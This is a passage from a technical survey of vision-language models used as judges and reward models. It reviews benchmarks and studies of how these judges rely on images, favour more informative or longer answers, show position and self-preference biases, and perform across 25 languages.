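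The training pairs have human labels, about 32,000 for text-to-image and 31,000 for editing. Gemini 3.1 Pro saw the label for each pair and wrote criteria and scores that led to it. The judge first learned to imitate these examples through supervised fine-tuning. It then practised scoring with GRPO, using the teacher's criteria and this reward:

$$R = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i \left(1 - \frac{|\Delta_i - \Delta_i^*|}{8}\right)$$

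Here Δᵢ is the difference between the judge's scores for the two pictures, and Δᵢ\* is the teacher's. The factor *φ*ᵢ is 1 if the judge and teacher favour the same picture, 0.6 if only one scores the pictures equally, and 0.1 if they favour different pictures. Suppose the teacher scores the first picture two points higher on the only criterion. The judge's reward is 0.875 if it scores that picture one point higher and about 0.06 if it scores it one point lower. The reward therefore depends mainly on choosing the picture the teacher favours on each criterion and only slightly on the size of the score difference.

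| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (tested by Hu and colleagues) | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| RubricRM, 9B | 72.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, the base of RubricRM | 66.3% | 64.4% |

With only 9 billion parameters, RubricRM roughly matches Gemini 3 Pro on these two tasks, although it needs a separate model for each. Most of the gain came from fine-tuning, which raised accuracy on editing from 64.4% to 73.8%, while GRPO added 1.6 points. Kan and colleagues also list Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its scores are identical to the ones Hu and colleagues gave for Gemini 3 Pro, so they were probably copied. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published scores for newer models on all four tasks.

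*Think Before You Score* also trains a judge to write its own criteria, but the judge scores each picture separately. The researchers found that rewarding the judge through the Bradley–Terry formula makes good pictures drift towards the top of the scale and bad ones towards the bottom, because a wider gap between the two scores always increases the reward, even after the order is right. The judge then can't distinguish a good picture from a slightly better one. Their solution gives full reward once a score is on the right side of the other picture's average score by a set margin, and no more for a wider gap.

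This judge scored 67.9% on text-to-image and 58.2% on editing, lower than RubricRM on both. The text-to-image figure excludes pairs where both pictures received the same score, so the two judges' results are not directly comparable.

### Video, audio and 3D objects

Two benchmarks share the name Omni-RewardBench. One belongs to *Omni-Reward*, presented at ICLR 2026, and covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. The other appeared at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, and tests judges on video and audio. Scores on one don't indicate how a judge would score on the other. All the results below are from the ICLR benchmark.

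The benchmark has 3,725 pairs in nine tasks, each with a written criterion, so the better answer depends on what the user cares about. Three doctoral students labelled every pair and could mark ties. With ties included, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall accuracy, at 66.5%. The six general-purpose models that could process sound averaged only 34.8% on generated audio, about the level of guessing among three options. Scores for edited images were also low, averaging 48.6% across the tested models. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

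*Omni-Reward* also trained a scalar reward model on 317,000 preference pairs. Training the base model only on generated images and videos raised its accuracy on 3D objects from 37.1% to 67.6%, although the training data contained none, and its accuracy on edited images from 39.3% to 60.3%. But accuracy on ordinary text answers fell from 61.4% to 52.3%, and on text answers about images from 51.9% to 45.8%. Training on all the data together raised accuracy on every task.

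## When the judge hardly uses the image

Many judges lose little accuracy when the image is removed, even though they can no longer check a description against it. When Zou and colleagues took the images away, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 0.99 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 3.20 points on VL-RewardBench. They attribute this to informativeness bias, the same preference for the fuller answer that misled Phi-4-Multimodal in the example of the cat on the laptop.

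### Accuracy with and without the image

The image reliance score (IRS) is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. In the notation used earlier for pairwise accuracy, it is

$$\text{IRS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(Q_i, I_i, y_i^c, y_i^r) = y_i^c\right] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(Q_i, y_i^c, y_i^r) = y_i^c\right]$$

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without image | With image | IRS | VL-RewardBench, without image | With image | IRS |
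|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46% | 66.45% | 0.99 | 57.92% | 61.12% | 3.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.94% | 66.92% | 1.98 | 53.71% | 56.25% | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 62.46% | 65.28% | 2.82 | 55.44% | 59.46% | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32% | 56.21% | 2.89 | 42.63% | 44.76% | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96% | 58.95% | −1.01 | 46.31% | 48.83% | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48% | 65.35% | −0.13 | 54.13% | 56.01% | 1.88 |

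A judge can legitimately get some verdicts right without the image, since the text alone can reveal an arithmetic mistake or an answer that ignores the question. But without the image, GPT-4o was 34.5 points short of perfect accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge, and adding the image raised its accuracy by only about one point, which could be due to chance. If the image changes whether the verdict is right on 20% of the 7,756 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.0 points. Under the same assumption, the margin on VL-RewardBench is about ±2.5 points, so the gain of 3.20 there is probably real.

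However, the IRS is a net figure. If the image corrects 11 verdicts in 100 and spoils 10, the IRS is 1, although the image changed 21 verdicts. A low IRS therefore means that the image adds little accuracy, but the image may still change many of the judge's verdicts.

In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) replaced the image with either a blank one or an unrelated one and counted how often the judge's verdict changed. For four commercial models, including GPT-4o, it changed in 77% of cases with a blank image and 57% with an unrelated one. For four general-purpose open models, the figures were 24% and 41%. The commercial models changed their verdicts more often when the image was blank than when it was unrelated, so a blank-image test partly measures whether the judge detects that the image is missing.

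### The pull of the more informative answer

Zou and colleagues define informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply, such as by adding facts, context or explanations. One of their examples is a photograph of a park bench with a request for the park's name. One answer correctly states that the name is not visible, while the other invents a name and claims that it is inscribed on the bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the picture did not show the park's name.

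To measure the bias, the researchers had GPT-4o read each request and its two answers, without the image, and choose the more informative answer. Its criteria were helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. These choices divide a benchmark into pairs where the better answer is also the more informative and pairs where it is the less informative. Informativeness bias (IB) is the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two groups:

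$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{better answer more informative}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{better answer less informative}}$$

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o scored 85.3% on the first group and 26.3% on the second, a bias of 59.0 points. Its overall accuracy hides this because the first group contains about 68% of the pairs:

$$0.68 \times 85.3\% + 0.32 \times 26.3\% \approx 66\%$$

With equal numbers of pairs in each group, the same judge would score much lower:

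$$0.50 \times 85.3\% + 0.50 \times 26.3\% \approx 56\%$$

If the more informative answer were the worse one in 60% of pairs, GPT-4o would do no better than guessing.

On this benchmark, a rule that always picked the more informative answer would match the human labels in 68% of pairs without using the image, slightly more than GPT-4o's 66.5%. GPT-4o's verdicts match that rule in about 82% of pairs.

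The two groups may also differ in difficulty, which could explain part of the 59-point gap. When the better answer is less informative, the worse one may be wrong only in a small visual detail, whereas a worse answer that is also less informative has two faults. But difficulty alone would push accuracy down towards 50%, and 26.3% is far below that, so something about the wrong answers must lead the judge to choose them.

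The image does reduce the bias somewhat. It helped judges more when the better answer was the less informative one, and removing it increased the bias by up to 18.6 points.

### Whether the bias is really about length

More informative answers are usually longer, so a preference for length could produce the same result. Zou and colleagues measured length bias the same way, by comparing accuracy when the better answer is longer with accuracy when it is shorter. Length bias was 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, well below their informativeness biases of 59.0 and 40.6.

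They then made the answers in each pair nearly equal in length. GPT-4o padded the shorter answer by repeating or rewording its content, under instructions to add no new information. The researchers kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most five words in length.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, before | Equal lengths | VL-RewardBench, before | Equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
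| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 52.9 | 40.2 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 42.3 |

Most of the bias remains, so telling a judge to ignore length, as many prompts do, cannot remove it. The figures for the remaining bias may be somewhat too high, though, because the padded answer is usually the less informative one, and padding makes it repetitive. If judges penalize repetition, that would also lead them to favor the more informative answer.

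### How reliable the labels are

GPT-4o both labelled informativeness and served as one of the judges. If it tends to favour the same answer in both roles, its measured bias is too large. This can't be the main explanation for the bias, because Llama-3.2-90B and LLaVA-1.6-34B show a similar bias under the same labels. People who read 100 pairs from each benchmark without the images also agreed with GPT-4o's choice on 91% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs and 94% of the VL-RewardBench pairs.

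Zou and colleagues found many mistakes in both benchmarks' labels for the better answer and corrected them by hand before their tests. In one pair from VL-RewardBench, the user asks which way to push a red car to bring it closer to an American flag. Both answers recommend left. The original label marks the answer with the longer explanation as better, though that explanation places the flag to the right of the car. The human annotators may have had some informativeness bias too.

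The researchers don't say how many labels they changed, so the effect on the measured bias is unknown. Their scores also can't be compared with those from the original benchmarks. For example, they report 61.1% for GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench, compared with the 65.8% reported when the benchmark came out. Differences in prompting may also contribute to that gap.

### BIRCH: correcting the answers before comparing them

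A judge that can answer the question correctly could use its own answer as a reference. Zou and colleagues tried this first. GPT-4o became better at rejecting informative but wrong answers, but it also began to reject correct details that its reference didn't mention. In one case it marked an answer down for correctly describing the position of a "No Stop" sign. Overall accuracy fell slightly. Giving the judge its own caption of the image didn't help either, because a caption often omits the detail in dispute.

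Their solution, BIRCH (Balanced Informativeness and Correctness with a Truthful Anchor), builds the reference from the two candidate answers:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image and corrects it. If an answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747 and the picture doesn't settle the model, the corrected version calls it a commercial airliner and explains that the exact model can't be confirmed.
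2. It merges the two corrected answers into one text, the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

The anchor covers every detail in either answer, whether confirmed, corrected or removed with an explanation, so the judge can check a claim without treating everything unfamiliar as an error. The table gives GPT-4o's results on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

| Method | Better answer more informative | Better answer less informative | IB | Overall |
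|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 66.5% |
| Own answer as reference | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 | 65.1% |
| BIRCH | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 | 75.8% |

BIRCH improved accuracy in both groups. GPT-4o still picked the more informative answer in about 79% of pairs, down from 82%, so most of the gain came from telling good and bad answers apart rather than from a weaker preference for informative answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 61.1% to 67.0%.

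Models with better vision gained more. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, Llama-3.2-90B rose from 65.3% to 75.1% and Gemini-2.5-Pro rose from 67.6% to 73.4%, but LLaVA-1.5-13B rose only from 56.2% to 59.5%. When GPT-5 rated the correctness of the texts, the original answers averaged 3.1 and 3.2, anchors written by Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 4.4, and anchors written by LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.7.

The method needs no training, but it roughly doubles the running time. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on one A100 graphics processor, the average time per pair rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds. The extra time matters little when ranking a few models, but reinforcement learning may require the judge to assess millions of answers.

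A large bias also remains. When the better answer was the less informative one, GPT-4o with BIRCH still scored 45.3%, worse than guessing. The correction sometimes fails. In one pair, the right figure was 5,200 million, but one answer gave 5.2 million and the wrong figure ended up in the anchor. In another pair, the anchor was sound, but the judge still preferred the more informative answer, which never mentioned what the balloon in question was filled with. Because the same model corrects and judges the answers, a misreading of the image can also go uncorrected at every step.

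*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) uses a different prompt for the same purpose. Its judge first describes the images, then lists the claims in each answer, checks them against its description, and finally evaluates and scores the answers. Describing the images first should help because models tend to attend less to an image as they write more text. With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, without further training, the prompt raised accuracy on *Multimodal RewardBench 2* from 62.4% to 66.2% for edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% for reasoning. Each test had only 500 pairs, so the gain for edited images is about the largest that chance could plausibly produce, and the gain for reasoning could easily be due to chance.

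After training, the same judge averaged 77.0% on the full benchmark, about level with Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%. The training also used labelled verdicts and a reward for consistency when the answers were swapped, so it is unclear how much of that result came from the order of the steps.

### Text-only shortcuts learned in training

A reward model can also learn from its training data to neglect the image. If the rejected answers in a dataset share some feature of wording, the model can identify them from the text alone, and the training loss does not push it to use the image.

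In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this with scalar reward models built on InternVL2-8B, an open VLM. They trained one model on each of three datasets, VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, which also supplied pairs for VL-RewardBench. POVID's makers inserted errors into correct answers, and for RLHF-V people corrected a model's mistakes. Li, Wen and colleagues then repeated the training and testing with all images removed.

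| Training data | Same dataset, with images | Same dataset, no images | Other two datasets, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 85.4% | 79.3% |
| POVID | 100.0% | 99.5% | 53.9% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 85.5% | 71.3% |
| Average | 91.4% | 90.1% | 68.1% |

The models were almost as accurate without images as with them on new pairs from the same dataset. They generalized poorly to other datasets, where their accuracy with images averaged 68.1%. The model trained on POVID did worst, scoring 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly below chance.

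Training with images didn't prevent the problem. When the researchers trained a model with images and removed them only for the test, its accuracy on the same dataset fell by just 2.8 points on average. They also split the pairs from other datasets by whether the text-only model judged them correctly. The models trained with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong, so they had mostly learned the same shortcuts.

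Length explains only a little of this. When the researchers balanced the test sets so that the chosen answer was longer as often as the rejected one, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly. In POVID, the inserted errors often describe things irrelevant to the request, so a model can learn to reject such descriptions without checking whether they are true.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

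The remedy by Li, Wen and colleagues is to train two reward models side by side, one with images and one without. The text-only model serves to identify pairs that a shortcut can solve. Each pair's loss in the main model is multiplied by

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{text}}}$$

where *L* is the Bradley–Terry loss of each model on that pair. Suppose the main model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, a loss of 0.31. If the text-only model has them the wrong way round by 1 point, its loss is 1.31 and the weight is 0.81. If it has them the right way round by 3 points, its loss is 0.05 and the weight is only 0.13. The pair that needs the image therefore counts about six times as much.

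A wrong label can also produce a high loss in the text-only model. But the main model will usually have a high loss on that pair too, which brings the weight to around 0.5. So the method gives mislabelled pairs more influence than easy pairs, but less than pairs that can be judged only with the image.

With these weights, average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller models gained less, with increases of 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 at 4 billion. Developers discard the text-only model after training, so using the reward model takes no more computation than before.

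The weighted models also selected better answers from 64 candidates in all nine combinations of training dataset and test. When trained on RLHF-V, the ordinary reward model selected answers that scored 39.9 on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, while the weighted model's selections scored 44.5. Answers without any selection scored 43.4. However, GPT-4o graded these answers, and its own informativeness bias could have affected the grades.

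### Whether detail alteration should reduce the bias

For open questions, Lin and colleagues alter details in an answer, which seems well suited to this problem because the altered answer is about as informative as the original.

The pairs are less balanced than this suggests, because the altered text matches the length and style of its own original, which may be longer or shorter than the other answer in the pair. These differences should cancel out across many pairs, but the two-order filter can reintroduce an imbalance. Suppose the unaltered answer is the more informative one in half of the pairs, and the judge is as biased as GPT-4o. If its verdicts in the two orders are independent, 73% of those pairs pass the filter (0.853²), but only 7% of the others do (0.263²). The unaltered answer would then be the more informative one in about 91% of the remaining pairs. If the second order never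 changed the verdict, the share would still be 76%.

The real imbalance is probably smaller, since two answers by the same model to the same request tend to be similarly detailed. But the imbalance still works against the purpose of the alteration, as does a judge's prompt that asks for depth and detail.

POVID also creates its rejected answers by inserting errors into correct text, and a model without images learned to recognise them almost perfectly. Lin and colleagues' method should leave fewer clues because it replaces details, whereas POVID often adds them. But some of its altered answers, like the one about colonial buildings, are still odd enough to reject without seeing the image.

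Park and colleagues provide the closest evidence that training with altered details can help. They trained Flex-Judge, a 7-billion-parameter judge, to rank a correct answer first, an answer with false visual details second, and an answer with both false details and faulty reasoning last. In tests with altered details, its error rate fell from 23.5% to 14.3%. Errors where the judge misread the image fell from 9.4% to 6.7%, and errors where it answered a direct question about the image correctly but still chose the wrong answer fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the judge making better use of what it could already see, which the judge in the park example failed to do.

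However, the test resembled the training data, and the gain over ordinary preference pairs on a general benchmark was small. Proprietary models such as GPT-5 also helped make the training data, so this was not self-training.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have measured informativeness bias or the image reliance score in a self-trained judge. Lin and colleagues report neither, so their judge's gain on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench could come from a weaker preference for invented details or from moving closer to guessing. Testing the original and final judges on equal numbers of pairs from the two informativeness groups, with and without images, would distinguish these explanations without further training.

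The training data could also change in two ways, neither of which needs human labels. The model could write the worse answer by altering a copy of the better one, which would make the two equally informative in every pair. Developers could also run the judge on the synthetic pairs without images and drop or down-weight those it still gets right in both answer orders, a simple version of the weighting by Li, Wen and colleagues.

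### Tests on newer judges

The models Zou and colleagues studied date from 2025 or earlier. Khanbayov and Kurban's October 2026 audit, which used two tests, included a newer model, Gemini-3.5-Flash.

The first test measures error detection. The judge scores two versions of a written solution, one correct and one with a single false claim about the image, and should score the correct version higher. Ties count as failures, so a judge that ignored the image would succeed at most half the time. In the second test, the researchers edit the image to make the false claim true and check whether the verdict on that solution changes. The result is the share of verdicts that change minus the share that change after an edit that doesn't affect the answer. The table gives averages over four datasets.

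| Judge | Detects the false claim | Verdict follows the edited image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 87% | 70% |
| VisualPRM-8B, trained to check reasoning steps | 85% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 43% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 65% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 48% | −1% |

Khanbayov and Kurban warn against relying on the second test alone, because a judge may use the original image well and still miss a small edit. On science questions, Llama-3.2-11B detected the false claim in all 22 cases, but its verdict never changed to match the edit. The self-trained judge started from this model, whose average near 50% hides large differences between tasks. Two of the four datasets had only 16 and 22 examples, so the averages are rough.

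Newer models do not always do better. Qwen3-VL-8B, which the researchers held back as a final check, detected 21% of the false claims about charts and 45% of those about visual illusions and similar puzzles. In some of these failures, the model may have given a tie rather than preferred the wrong answer.

Kumar and colleagues also removed or shuffled the images for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and found that accuracy fell close to guessing. Their choice of pairs may explain why this model appears to use images much more than GPT-4o did in its tests. Half of the pairs were edited pictures, so removing the images removed the answers being judged. The other half were reasoning problems, on which the model was only a few points above guessing even with the original images.

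Gemini-3.5-Flash's 87% is good evidence that a recent judge can use the image when the two texts are otherwise alike. The model has not been tested on pairs where the wrong answer is also the more informative one, and there appear to be no published informativeness scores for any model newer than the Gemini 2.5 family.

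## Order, length, self-preference and language

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested whether 26 VLMs use everything they receive when acting as judges. They altered the image, the question or both in nine ways and kept the answer the same, so any change in the answer's score comes from the altered input. They call a judge's failure to combine the question, the image and the answer "compositional bias".

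### Altered questions and images

The benchmark has 1,804 samples, about 200 for each type of alteration, with images from 29 existing datasets of photographs, charts, documents, screens and exam problems. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, once with the original input and once with the altered one. The score should fall if the alteration removes or contradicts the evidence, and stay the same if the alteration is irrelevant.

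For an original score *y* and a new score *ŷ*, Lee and colleagues define one measure for each case:

$$\text{BD} = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}\right] \qquad \text{BC} = \text{mean}\left[1-\frac{|y-\hat{y}|}{\max(y-1,\,10-y)}\right]$$

Bias-Deviation (BD) is the share of the possible drop in a score that occurred, and Bias-Conformity (BC) measures how stable the score is. Higher values are better for both. If a score falls from 9 to 7, BD is 0.25 and BC is 0.75.

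| Alteration | Measure | Average of all judges | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image instead of the original | BD | 0.287 | 0.912 | 0.192 |
| No question | BD | 0.317 | 0.278 | 0.211 |
| Black image and no question | BD | 0.547 | 0.988 | 0.200 |
| Unrelated question | BD | 0.976 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Unrelated image | BD | 0.516 | 0.955 | 0.296 |
| Detailed caption added to the question | BC | 0.856 | 0.936 | 0.911 |
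| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | BC | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0.961 |
| Image rotated, mirrored or recoloured | BC | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.867 |
| Words from the question written on the image | BC | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.908 |
| Average | | 0.679 | 0.869 | 0.616 |

A judge that gave every answer the same score would get 0 on the five BD tests and 1 on the four BC tests, for an average of 0.444. GPT-5.1's average is closer to 0.444 than to Gemini 3 Pro's. Nearly all the judges reacted strongly to an unrelated question, but many hardly reacted to an unrelated image. In one case, Lee and colleagues replaced a financial report with a picture of elephants. The judge identified the picture as unrelated, then assessed only whether the answer's arithmetic was consistent.

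Some of the low scores may not be errors. An answer often restates its question, as in "the tag on the shirt with white text indicates the size as M", so a judge can still check it against the image when the question is missing. Mirroring an image can also change the right answer to a question about left and right.

Requiring a score from 1 to 10 also causes some of the failures. When the researchers allowed "N/A", GPT-5 mini used it for 87% of the answers that came with neither a question nor an image. Counting each "N/A" as a full drop would raise its BD on that test from 0.34 to about 0.89. When only the image was replaced with a black one, the model usually still gave a score. It used "N/A" for only 9% of those answers, and the same calculation would raise BD from 0.11 to just 0.20.

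Prompting the judge to inspect each input in turn helped somewhat. It raised GPT-5 mini's BD from 0.111 to 0.372 with a black image and from 0.183 to 0.399 with an unrelated one, but lowered its BD with an unrelated question from 0.995 to 0.852 and its average BC from 0.916 to 0.889. Training a model as a judge didn't solve the problem either. LLaVA-Critic, which was trained this way, averaged 0.647 with 7 billion parameters and 0.628 with 72 billion.

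### Why accuracy can hide position bias

In a swap test, the judge sees each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. A judge that always picks the answer shown first is right only when the better answer comes first, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. Comparing the two verdicts on each pair shows whether the judge is favoring the first position or guessing at random.

| Judge | Accuracy | Right in both orders | Prefers the same answer in both orders |
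|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer, which is better in half of the pairs | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Knows the better answer in half of the pairs, otherwise picks the first | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows the better answer in half of the pairs, otherwise guesses | 75% | 62.5% | 75% |

The third judge shows that consistency is no proof of good judgment, so a test should report both accuracy and consistency.

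Lee and colleagues ran the swap test on 200 samples and found that consistency varied widely among five VLMs, but they give the values only in a chart. For video, *AesRM* (2026) reports that an existing reward model, UniRM, reversed its preference in 29.9% of pairs on one benchmark and 10.4% on another. The problem is also common in text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to pick a winner in 1,200 pairs, and swapping the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of their preferences, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

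A judge whose verdict changes when the options are swapped isn't always guessing, because the order can affect whether it notices a flaw it can identify. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked language models to choose between original machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the clearest position biases, but when it chose correctly in only one order, its reasons in that order identified the flaw 92% of the time.

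Laskar and colleagues measured position bias as the difference in accuracy between the original and reversed answer orders. This works only if the better answer usually has the same position in the original data. If it comes first in half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% in both orders and appears unbiased. On their multilingual version of VL-RewardBench, the difference ranged from 2.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B to 55.9 for InternVL-3.5-2B. On questions about charts, none of the 15 open models exceeded 6.2 points. The judges may be less biased on charts, but a more even mix of positions in that dataset could produce the same result.

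### What reduces position bias

The simplest remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the judge's preference changes. This doubles the number of judge calls and, for the worst of the text judges above, would leave about half of the pairs without a winner. Like the two-order filter, it doesn't remove errors that the judge makes in both orders.

Training can make a judge's verdicts less sensitive to answer order. For text, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomised the order during reinforcement learning, and the resulting judge's scores changed little when the answers were swapped. An earlier model, RRM-7B, scored 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other on an instruction-following test.

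Kumar and colleagues calculate the consistency reward in training by cutting off the judge's reasoning after the image descriptions and claim checks, swapping the answers, and having the judge rewrite only the evaluation and scores. This takes less computation than a second full judgment, but an error in the descriptions affects both verdicts.

*VisionQ* (2026), whose judges compare the outputs of computer-vision methods on a named criterion, found that training made a judge less dependent on position but not more responsive to the question. When the researchers moved the outputs to new positions, the trained judge chose the same output as before on 58% of questions, compared with 37% for the base model. But changing the criterion altered fewer of the trained judge's answers than of the base model's.

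### Wordier versions of the same answer

A longer answer may be better because it contains more, so a test of length bias has to keep the content the same. Lee and colleagues added redundant sentences to answers by hand, presented the original and padded versions in both orders, and measured how often the judge preferred the original. Some judges strongly favoured the padded version, and the five VLMs did worse on this test than on the swap test.

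That comparison somewhat overstates the difference. In the swap test, the two answers differ in content, so a judge can consistently prefer one. In the length test, the two versions differ only in padding, so a judge that ignored it would score about 50%. Only a score well below 50% shows a preference for longer answers.

Most tested remedies for length bias come from text models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) trained reward models on extra pairs that counteract a preference for length, jargon and vagueness. The models' preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people, so about half of the excess over human preferences remained. The average score on RewardBench dropped by only about 0.9%.

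*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several newer reward models penalise long answers, and that efforts to remove length bias can make a model prefer a short wrong answer to a correct one.

A length penalty can also replace one problem with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward that fell as its answers grew longer. The answers became shorter, but the model expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

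The researchers also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it to another feature. To find out, developers have to examine the answers that the model produces after training and measure several features at once. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed the bias. For VLM judges, making the answers equally long left most of the informativeness bias in place (see the previous section).

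### Whether judges favour their own answers

Lee and colleagues compared the scores that three VLMs gave to their own answers and to each other's, and found that the judges tended to score their own higher. But a judge can also give its own answers higher scores because they are better.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, separated these two explanations. Twelve VLMs each wrote captions for 4,500 images, and every model scored all 54,000 captions, once with human captions as a reference and once without. The researchers first rescaled each judge's average scores to remove differences in strictness. They then compared each judge's score for a model's captions with the scores that all the judges gave that model:

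$$s_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - \text{mean}_j(z_{ij})}{\text{std}_j(z_{ij})}$$

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is judge *j*'s rescaled score for the captions by model *i*. If a model's captions really are better, the other judges should rate them highly too, which raises the mean. A positive score for *i* = *j* means the judge rated its own captions higher than the judges did on average.

All 12 models had positive scores for their own captions, both with and without references. If each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, all 12 would be positive once in 4,096 times. Without references, the scores ranged from 0.86 for Molmo-7B to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B. GPT-4o scored 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.84. In one example, Gemini gave full marks to its own caption, which described wood as beehives and included a beekeeper who wasn't there.

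These scores measure how unusual a judge's opinion is, not how many points of favouritism it adds. With 12 judges, the score can't exceed about 3.3, so InternVL2.5-8B is close to the maximum. But if the other judges agree closely, even a small difference can produce a high score.

A judge can also favour models related to it. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30. A judge trained from Llama could therefore distort a comparison between Llama and other models. This matters less for Lin and colleagues' training pairs, because the same model writes both answers in each pair.

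### What several judges can fix

Combining judges can cancel preferences that differ between them. Koyama and colleagues combined the scores of five VLMs, with weights fitted to human ratings. The score for InternVL2.5-8B's captions fell from 3.03 when the model judged them itself to 0.34 with the combined judge. For GPT-4o's captions, it fell from 1.08 to 0.23. The combined judge marked down captions by one of its members, LLaVA-OneVision, with a score of −0.90. It agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o alone on one test (rank correlations of 0.564 and 0.561) and slightly less well on another (0.590 and 0.615).

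Mistakes that the judges share are harder to remove. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven companies on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth depends on φ, the average correlation between their errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\phi}$$

The nine judges had a correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. On the first dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. On a second dataset, the majority vote was right 77.7% of the time and the best single judge 84.2%.

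These were text tasks, so the numbers may differ for VLMs. But during the construction of VL-RewardBench, all four small models misjudged thousands of the same pairs, which suggests that VLMs share many errors too. A panel of judges is therefore better at reducing self-preference than at reducing a shared preference for detailed answers.

### Judging in 25 languages

All the accuracy figures so far in this section come from tests in English or aren't broken down by language. For *Lost in Translation*, Laskar and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro translate the questions and answers of VL-RewardBench into 24 other languages and kept the images the same. They tested 22 VLMs.

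| Judge | Average of 25 languages | English | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 78.1% | 78.6% | 76.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 76.7% | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.8% | 69.6% | 62.0% |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 56.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.0% | 50.2% | 40.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 40.2% | 37.9% |

GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 80.6% and 82.5% in every language. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did no better in English, so language does not explain its low average.

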